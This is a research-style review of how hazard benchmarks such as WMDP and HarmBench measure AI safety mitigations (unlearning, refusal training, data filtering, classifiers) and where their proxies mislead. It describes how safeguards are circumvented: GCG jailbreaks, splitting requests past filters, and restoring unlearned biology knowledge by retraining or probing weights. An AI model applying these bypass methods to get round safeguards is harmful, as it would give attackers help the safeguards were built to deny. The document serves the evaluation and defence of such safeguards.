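# Proxy formats in hazard benchmarks and what they let a safety mitigation prove

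## Hazard benchmarks and what a mitigation is supposed to show

A hazard benchmark is a test set that measures how able or willing an AI model is to help cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers publish benchmark scores in the documents that accompany a new model, and outside researchers use many of the same tests to compare safety techniques. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological-risk evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

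Almost all of these tests measure a proxy that stands in for harm, because measuring harm itself would be too dangerous, expensive or slow. The proxy may be the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly, or the share of harmful requests it complies with.

The choice of proxy matters most when someone tries to make a model safer. A mitigation is any change to a model or its deployment meant to reduce harmful assistance, and the usual evidence that one works is a lower benchmark score. A lower score does not prove that a malicious user gets less real help.

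### Why the tests use proxies

A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, with the correct answers marked. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *The WMDP Benchmark* for building the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of dangerous knowledge, and removed anything their experts flagged as sensitive.

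Tests with human participants have the same problem, since nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. They are also slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive from week to week. Red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model, is quicker, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) objects that manual red teaming scales poorly. An automatic test, by contrast, can be run on every version of a model.

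Developers keep private tests, some of them closer to the real hazard, but outside researchers cannot use these to test whether a new safety technique works. Li and colleagues add that private tests tend to cover a few specific routes to harm, so a low score on them is little evidence about the other routes. The results are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's bioweapons trial for Claude Opus 4, which put the threshold for significant additional risk at five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. The threshold is therefore 125%, which is possible only if the scale runs past 100, and Anthropic did not publish the scale.

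People without access to private tests rely on public ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report on a range of models, says it uses benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world assistance because it lacked human studies and the more hazardous private datasets. Private tests can use proxies too. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's private biology tests target work on harmful agents or on "intentional proxies of those agents".

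Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, that a proxy task should predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy that barely met this standard would leave about three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

### Four kinds of mitigation

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model keeps its hazardous knowledge, and a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help it has learned to refuse) can still elicit it.

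Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model and keep the rest. If it works, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge because the model no longer has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry overview, cautions that modest effort may reverse unlearning.

With data filtering, developers remove hazardous texts before they train the model, so that it never learns them. It is hard to find all such texts without also removing useful biology. The model may also work out missing information from harmless material.

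Filters on inputs and outputs do not change the model itself. A separate classifier, often itself a language model, reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it labels harmful. Users can sometimes get past it by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, and a strict filter also blocks requests from legitimate scientists.

These differences determine which mitigations each proxy can detect. A multiple-choice knowledge test suits unlearning and data filtering, but it measures refusal training poorly, because a model can choose the right answer and still refuse to write out a procedure. For refusal training and filters, researchers count how many harmful requests succeed. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately left competence out of that count, so an attack counts as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even when the code it writes is wrong.

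### Uplift, and the real effect of a mitigation

What a mitigation should reduce is uplift, the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have access to the model:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

An attacker without the model still has search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and other AI models, so uplift is what the model adds to these. The natural way to estimate it is a controlled trial in which one group gets the model and another does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes a policy that promises such trials and criticises it for never specifying how much uplift would count as "material".

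Some writers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with the model by performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same with the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose one group's chance of success rises from 1% to 5% and another's from 50% to 54%. The difference is four points in both cases, but the ratios are 5 and 1.08. A ratio highlights gains among people who could do almost nothing before. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, which is closer to what a mitigation is meant to prevent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, when it uses the word "uplift"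 at all, has meant changes in performance between model versions, with no human in the comparison.

Neither probability means much without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who reaches the model only through its provider's interface. The benchmark score would be the same if that attacker could download the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but Li and colleagues concede that unlearned information would then be trivial to put back.

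The real effect of a mitigation is then the fall in uplift:

$$\text{real effect} = \text{uplift before} - \text{uplift after}$$

If the attacker's other means stay the same, the baseline cancels out, and the mitigation's effect is the drop in the attacker's chance of success with the model. An attacker who finds the mitigated model useless can go back to those other means and still have the baseline chance of success, so a mitigation cannot normally remove more uplift than the model gave. If the model gave none, the mitigation has no real effect, however far the model's score falls. The exception is an attacker who trusts wrong answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists deliberate training on false information as an experimental technique for misleading attackers in this way.

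The ceiling can also drop without any change to the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have raised P(success without it). SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models give little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

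What papers report looks quite different. Li and colleagues report that unlearning cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on their biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Mazeika and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, usually under jailbreaks, whose responses a judge labels harmful. The judge is a program or model that does the labelling. For N prompts x₁ to x_N, all aimed at drawing a harmful behaviour y out of a model f, their formula is

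$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where c is the judge, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no attacker with a goal, no alternative means and no completed task.

### From a lower score to less harm

Getting from the reported score to the real effect takes three inferences: from the score to what the model knows or does, from there to the help an attacker can obtain, and from that help to completed harm. Any of these inferences can fail even if the other two hold.

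A benchmark score doesn't reliably show what a model knows when something else can change the score. Accuracy on a quiz can fall because the model has lost the facts, or because training has damaged the way it chooses among four letters. A refusal can also look like ignorance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records a 3–4% refusal rate for one model on Meta's biology proxies, which is small but enough to show the problem. Attack success rates can be misleading in a similar way. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the string-matching judges of earlier papers, changing the number of tokens (word fragments) generated during the test could change the rate by up to 30% for the same model.

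Multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would provide what it knows in a useful and timely way, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so even an accurate score can overstate how much the model would help an attacker. The score can also understate that help. A model that has lost certain facts may infer them from related ones or work from documents the attacker supplies, and a model that refuses under the tested jailbreaks may comply under others. A single percentage also does not show how much effort an attack takes, which matters because an hour's delay would hardly hinder someone with months to spend. Clymer and colleagues propose recording how long a red team needs to get each harmful request answered, with every answer graded from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's answer).

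An attacker who gets help still needs materials, equipment and manual skill, and risks being discovered. Ho and Berg note that existing evaluations barely test hands-on laboratory skill or access to infrastructure, though they suspect that sceptics overstate how much laboratory skill matters. Taking away textbook knowledge prevents no harm if the attacker would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Li and colleagues argue, however, that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken these physical barriers, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. Both positions are plausible, and a question set cannot show which is right.

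A low score on such a test is informative for an ordinary model, which does badly because it knows little about the subject and so probably lacks related knowledge that the test doesn't cover. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, and Ho and Berg likewise call poor results a good sign and good results highly ambiguous. After unlearning, however, a model does badly because it was trained to, so separate evidence is needed to show that it lacks knowledge of the rest of the subject. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on their benchmark alone can give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning."

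The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's score on the chemistry questions of WMDP and adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability. By the same reasoning, a lower score after a mitigation does not establish that the model has lost capability.

### Benchmarks published together with a mitigation

Two of the most used hazard benchmarks were each released with a mitigation. Li and colleagues released WMDP with an unlearning method. One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions and calls the method CUT, while the version in the conference proceedings has 3,668 and calls it RMU. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, a list of 510 harmful behaviours with a procedure for scoring attacks, alongside R2D2, a defence that trains a model against jailbreaks as an algorithm generates them.

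Publishing a benchmark together with a mitigation has advantages. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in the literature on automated attacks before HarmBench, and results from one could not be compared with results from another. A shared benchmark makes results comparable, and a mitigation published with it shows that the score can be changed and gives later methods a baseline to beat. Li and colleagues thought the lack of a public benchmark was what held back research on unlearning hazardous knowledge.

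The same arrangement encourages developers to tune mitigations to the test format. They know exactly how their mitigation will be scored, and later developers compete on the same score. CUT trains a model to forget a set of texts that includes the source papers for the biology questions. R2D2 trains a model against one attack, GCG, and works best against that attack. GCG succeeds 5.9% of the time on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more robust models in the comparison. The improvement is smaller against attacks unlike GCG.

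Both teams took precautions against methods that fit their benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of their behaviours as a test set and forbid anyone to tune on them, after finding that several earlier papers reported results on the same metric their method optimised. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, and they checked CUT on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. These precautions guard against a method that fits particular questions or requests, but much less against one that fits the form of the test, because the withheld questions were also multiple-choice and the 410 reserved behaviours go through the same scoring procedure as the rest.

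## Multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge

Many researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model report the result as a score on WMDP, so the meaning of that result depends on what the questions measure. The questions cover topics close to knowledge that is too dangerous to publish, and they offer four answers to choose from, whereas an attacker would want open-ended help. Some evidence suggests that the nearby topics are a fair substitute. The four-option format is a weaker one, because models can answer about half of the biology questions correctly when shown only the answer options.

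### From threat models to questions

Li and colleagues wrote a threat model for each subject, then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. In biology, the attacker plans an attack, finds or designs an agent, builds it, tests it and revises the design. In cybersecurity, the attacker gathers information about a target, finds and exploits a weakness, and keeps control of the compromised machine. In chemistry, the attacker obtains materials, synthesises and purifies the chemical, then transports and deploys it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000.

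The writers based their questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. Neighbours matter most in chemistry, where a single topic such as synthesis contains both harmless and very sensitive questions. The writers stayed near the boundary between the two. A cyberweapon has components (a payload, a trigger, a means of infection), and the questions cover the ones used mainly for attack.

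Components make the most convincing proxies, since an attacker who can't build the payload has no weapon. Precursors are less convincing because a language model may pick up a later result from a single paper without the background, whereas a scientist usually learns the earlier work first. Li and colleagues expect unlearning the precursor to remove much of the knowledge that builds on it, which is plausible but needs testing.

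After a first round of expert flagging, two further experts judged every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. This screening limits what the test can cover. For example, Li and colleagues left out further material on releasing pandemic pathogens. They also say the questions on reconstructing viruses and getting access to pathogens mostly cover information that a low-skilled person could readily find online. Making a model forget this information lowers its WMDP score but does little to hinder an attacker who has a search engine.

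The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 questions has 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. An average over the whole test would mostly reflect cybersecurity, so it makes sense to report the three subjects separately, as researchers generally do. Coverage within each subject is also uneven. About two thirds of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and building exploits, and only 21 concern reconnaissance.

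The widely used release is smaller. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the implementation in a test library from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 3,668 questions and gives no reason for the difference. The biology part has 1,273 questions, 247 fewer than in the longer version. Scores from the two versions are closely related but not exactly interchangeable.

### How a prompt becomes a percentage

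Li and colleagues give the model no worked examples. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about biology (or another subject). The question follows, then four options lettered A to D, then the word "Answer:". At this point the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The test program ignores every token except the four letters, takes the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer and compares it with the key. For N questions, where z is the logit of a letter and y the correct letter,

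$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} z_\ell(\text{prompt}_i), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Blind guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on 1,273 questions and about 2.1 points on 412. A biology score of 26% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but 30% is not.

When the answer is taken from the logits of the four letters, the model writes nothing, so it can't refuse or admit ignorance. The letter with the highest logit counts as its answer, even if the most probable next word is the start of an apology. Inspect Evals instead prompts the model to write its chosen letter and calculates accuracy from the written answers. A refusal contains no letter and presumably counts as wrong, so a model that often refuses could score below the 25% expected from guessing while knowing most of the answers.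 Anyone comparing a developer's score with one from a research paper should first check which method each used.

### What low and high scores show

Li and colleagues claim that low scores probably reflect missing knowledge, but they caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. It may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Li and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a fact may score as well as one that understands it.

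The claim about low scores depends on a model choosing the right letter when it knows the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold more knowledge than its logits reveal. A model that has rarely seen multiple-choice tests might also do badly on a subject it knows.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without texts on dual-use biology. To check whether this filtering had also removed practice with the multiple-choice format, they gave one unfiltered and one filtered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, a general exam-style test of 57 subjects, after screening out biology research. Both models gained about two points on a set of WMDP biology questions, and the gap of nearly ten points between them hardly changed, so the filtered model's low score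 seems to reflect missing knowledge.

The cybersecurity questions fit the claim less well. In the 4,157-question version, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions are about assembly code, program functions or network packets. Li and colleagues meant these to test reasoning about code and data as well as knowledge. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology and 51.8% on cybersecurity, and the lower score may reflect its skill at reading assembly as much as its knowledge of hacking.

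The claim is therefore reasonable for an ordinary model that has had practice with the format, at least in biology.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues used their 122 withheld biology questions as a private test of especially hazardous knowledge. They ran two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both the private and the public questions. Each model scored about the same on the two sets, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

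The unlearning method never trained on the private questions, yet scores on them fell along with the public scores. This is evidence that the effect extended to content beyond the material that was safe to publish. But the check covers only two models and one unlearning method, and a score on 122 questions has a standard error of about four points, so it could miss a modest difference between the two sets. Li and colleagues report no such check for chemistry or cybersecurity.

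Comparing scores on the public and private questions cannot test the format, because both sets were written and scored the same way and gave four options per question. If unlearning had left the knowledge in place and only disrupted the choice of a letter whenever a prompt mentioned pathogens, both scores would still have fallen together, as they did. Clues in the wording of the options would also raise both scores if the writers had left them in both sets. Testing the format would require asking the models the same 122 questions without the options and having experts grade the written answers.

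The check shows that models with lower WMDP scores do worse on a second, more sensitive set of questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues claim more for it, citing it as a demonstration that such models are less capable of malicious use.

### Answers that a model can guess

Clues in the wording are common. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A program can apply this rule by counting characters, without any knowledge of biology.

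Examiners have a standard correction for guessing, and it is worth seeing how it handles this case. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For the longest-answer rule, the correction for guessing gives (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.28. Because the correction assumes random guesses, it gives this rule a score equivalent to knowing 28% of the material, even though applying the rule requires no knowledge of it.

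Suppose instead that a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer, and that its knowledge is unrelated to option length. Its guesses are then right 46% of the time, and the formula becomes k = (accuracy − 0.46)/0.54. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.79%. By the standard correction it knows 37% of the material, and by the adjusted one 13%. Nobody knows how much the model relies on length, so neither figure is a measurement, but a score in the low fifties could reflect very different amounts of knowledge. At 90% accuracy the two corrections give 87% and 81%, but the open models in these two papers start between 53% and 76%, where the gap is wider.

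Length is only one possible clue to the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 probably did not get its score by memorising the questions, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. It did slightly better without the questions than the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model did with them.

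A failed experiment in the same paper also suggests that the score can rise without any gain in correct knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite texts on dual-use biology to contain false information, then added the rewritten texts to the late stages of training, hoping to reduce hazardous knowledge further. Scores on the biology tests often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the text about biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting.

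### Two corrected subsets

O'Brien and colleagues made two subsets of the biology questions to reduce the problem. For the robust subset, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, nearly a third of the total, which left 868. On those 868, the three models' accuracy from the options alone works out at 34%, 29% and 27%, much closer to chance. Some of that drop is automatic, because the removals were based on the same models' answers, and another model might still answer correctly from clues in the options.

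The subsets change how well a mitigation appears to work. This table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and of two models trained on filtered data, one with a stricter filter than the other:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

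The strong filter lowers the score by 12.9 points on the full question set but by only 8.5 on the robust subset, so about a third of the apparent effect disappears. The strong filter also looks slightly better than the weak one on the full set and slightly worse on the robust subset, although both differences are within the noise.

The strong filter cut the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points (middle column). This is odd, because removing biology texts from the training data should barely affect questions that need no biology. One explanation is that some of these questions do test knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues print an example about an influenza enzyme in which only one of the four options is a true statement about the virus, so a model that knows basic virology can pick it without reading the question. The robust subset therefore probably excludes some valid questions, and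 the 8.5-point drop may understate what filtering removed.

The other subset changes the format. In the cloze format, the model never sees the four options together. The program runs it four times per question, each time with one option placed after the question, and calculates how probable the model finds that text. For an option a made of tokens a₁ to a_T, and a question q, the score is the average

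$$s(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Dividing by T keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer, so chance accuracy is still 25%. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with an option like "Both A and C", and kept the remaining 1,076.

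The cloze format never shows a model the options together, so the model can't compare them and eliminate the implausible ones. But a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to its printed wording, so the cloze format tends to understate knowledge, while the ordinary format overstates it. The filtered models score at chance on the cloze questions and well above chance on the robust ones, so whether they appear to know any of this biology depends partly on the format. At least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions are still in the cloze subset, so the two corrections deal with different problems and neither replaces the other.

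### Frontier models near the ceiling

Much larger models have nearly exhausted the test. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, publishes WMDP scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. GPT-4's scores, from Li and colleagues' 4,157-question version, are included for a rough comparison:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
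|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

xAI quotes far lower human baselines, 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry, but adds that they probably underestimate how well experts do in their own speciality.

Grok's score on WMDP's biology questions has stayed at 90% or 91% for three models in a row, and chance could explain the differences. Over the same releases, xAI's reported accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test of laboratory troubleshooting, rose from 54% to 67.4%. WMDP's biology questions no longer show whether a new Grok model knows more than the last one. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, since some of the keyed answers look debatable. In one question that O'Brien and colleagues print, the keyed answer is A, although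 option D reads "Both A and C".

Li and colleagues suggested using WMDP as a warning sign, with a score above some threshold prompting closer evaluation, for example by human red teams. This works only while some models score below the threshold. xAI treats its biology and chemistry tests as safety-threshold evaluations. It places Grok 4.6 below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge and takes this to indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". If a score of 90% is compatible with limited uplift, WMDP leaves little room for a score that would indicate more, and the judgement has to rest on other tests.

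Saturation is less of a problem when measuring mitigations, because a model that scores 90% can fall a long way before it reaches chance. But the test is insensitive to the knowledge that separates new models from old ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, already answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. A mitigation that returned Grok 4.6 to GPT-4's level of knowledge would lower its WMDP score by about eight points, even if it removed most of what makes the newer model more useful to an attacker.

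xAI's published scores are no evidence about its own mitigations in any case. The company ran these tests without its production safeguards, in order to measure what the model can do unrestricted. xAI did respond to Grok 4.20's results by adding filters that block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but a test run without the filters can't show whether they work.

### General ability and the WMDP score

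WMDP scores tend to rise with general ability. In Li and colleagues' results, Zephyr-7B scored 58.5% on MMLU and 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions, Yi-34B scored 72.9% and 76.3%, and GPT-4 scored 83.4% and 81.6%. The models' WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity scores rise in the same order. Three models are too few to establish how close the relationship is, and some of it may come from the format, since skill at choosing among four options raises scores on both tests. But a model that knows more about most subjects probably also knows more virology.

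A mitigation can therefore lower the WMDP score by making the model worse at everything. SSD, one of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried, did roughly this when they applied it to Zephyr-7B to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It cut the biology score by 10 points, but it also cut the MMLU score by 17 points and the chemistry score by 8, although chemistry was not a target. Someone who saw only the chemistry result might think SSD had successfully removed chemical-weapons knowledge.

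A mitigation can also lower a model's score on hazard questions without lowering its general score nearly as much. O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model scored about ten points lower than the unfiltered one on the robust biology questions but only one point lower on MMLU, so general damage can't explain much of the gap. This is why papers on mitigations report a general test alongside WMDP. A fall in the WMDP score means little without one.

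MMLU is an imperfect control, however, because it has the same four-option format. A mitigation that impairs a model's ability to choose the right letter on every subject will lower both scores. But if it impairs that ability only on questions about pathogens, it will lower the WMDP score, leave the MMLU score almost unchanged, and look exactly like a precise removal of knowledge.

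## Unlearning: whether a score at chance means the knowledge is gone

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP brings a model close to chance on the biology questions and barely lowers its MMLU score. Li and colleagues argued that such a model lacks the knowledge, but later experiments suggest otherwise. In the small open models tested, most of the knowledge was still in the weights, and people with access to the weights could recover it. People who can only chat with the model seem to recover much less, so the method's value depends heavily on whether an attacker has the weights.

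### How CUT and RMU work

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. CUT and RMU, the two versions of the method, train the model to distort these activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text.

The hazardous text is the forget set. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from GitHub and kept those that another language model rated as detailed guidance on offensive hacking. The ordinary text is the retain set, for which they used Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled retain sets on general biology and computing, but the method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common, because related texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

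In the RMU version, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here M_updated(t) is the vector of activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, L_x is the number of tokens in text x, **u** is a vector of length one, and c sets how far to push along it. Training lowers this loss by moving the activations towards the target c**u**. The loss reaches zero only when every token of every hazardous text has the same activations, so the later layers could not distinguish one word from another.

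The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The full loss is a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, in which a larger α protects ordinary ability more strongly. The right α varies greatly between models. In CUT, Li and colleagues set it to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B.

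The two versions differ in how they choose the direction. RMU draws **u** at random once and keeps it fixed, whereas CUT derives the direction from keywords that name the hazardous topics. The random direction works about as well, which suggests that the direction need not be related to ignorance of the subject. Li and colleagues think the method works because it makes the activations very large, and later layers have trouble processing them.

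RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. The other layers keep their original weights and any facts stored in them. Li and colleagues concede that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### The original results

These are the CUT results for two open models. The virology, college biology and computer security rows come from MMLU. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in conversation out of ten.

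| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
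| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

CUT did far better than the three older methods in the comparison. One of them, SCRUB, left Zephyr-7B with 51.9% on MMLU, which looks like moderate damage, but reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, to 1.43. A conversation test is worth running because a model can evidently keep most of its exam score while losing nearly all its ability to hold a conversation.

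CUT's worst result is in the virology row, where both models dropped to about chance on ordinary exam questions. The loss barely changes the MMLU average because virology is one of 57 subjects. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the retain set, because its Wikipedia articles provide no basis for separating introductory virology from hazardous virology.

The same thing happened when CUT was used on harmless subjects. Unlearning law lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the targeted law subjects from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also lowered the score on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning physics barely changed the mathematics score, though that score was only 34.6% to begin with, so the model had little mathematical knowledge to lose. CUT seems to disable topics related to the forget set as well as the set itself, and it is hard to control how far this spreads.

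Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge could be recovered. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer it did only slightly better than chance. This rules out the possibility that the model still works out the answer internally but fails to say it. However, the unlearning method distorts the activations for these questions, so the probe would fail even if the facts were intact in the weights.

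As a second check, Li and colleagues ran GCG, the automated jailbreak mentioned earlier, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. The researchers call the experiment qualitative, and two questions are very few.

An unlearned version of Mistral-7B failed the third check, regaining its performance on the cybersecurity questions after further training. Li and colleagues say that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models. They describe the extra training once as using ordinary computing texts and once as using the forget set. If the texts were ordinary, the knowledge must have stayed in the model, but if they came from the forget set, the model may have learned it again.

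### Hidden and removed knowledge

A score at chance could mean that unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it. Knowledge is removed if the only way to get it back is to teach it again, and hidden if the facts remain in the weights but something stops the model from using them. To tell which happened, researchers try to restore the score without supplying the missing facts.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ran this kind of test on three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They made the second with NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, and the third with ordinary refusal training limited to the same topics. With full access to the weights, they tried five recovery methods. Only one involved further training, so the other four could bring out only what the weights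 already held.

The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The last row is from a separate experiment, in which the researchers briefly trained each model on text that did not contain the tested knowledge.

| Biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the mitigation | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Least successful of the five methods | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
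| Most successful of the five methods | 64.7% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After brief training on unrelated text | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

A simple measure of how much came back is the share of the lost accuracy that the recovery restored:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{recovered}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

For the unrelated text, R is 92% for RMU, 66% for NPO and 80% for refusal training. With more text of this kind, all three models recovered fully. The text could not have taught the models the answers to over a thousand biology questions, so the answers must have been in the weights.

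RMU almost completely resisted one of the five methods, which reads answers from the intermediate layers. This agrees with the failed linear probe. The other four methods brought the RMU model's score back up to between 53.9% and 64.7%. On this evidence, RMU is no more durable than refusal training against someone who has the weights, although unlearning was supposed to be more durable. The NPO model's score recovered less, but NPO also lowered its MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU, so some of the remaining loss may have been in general ability.

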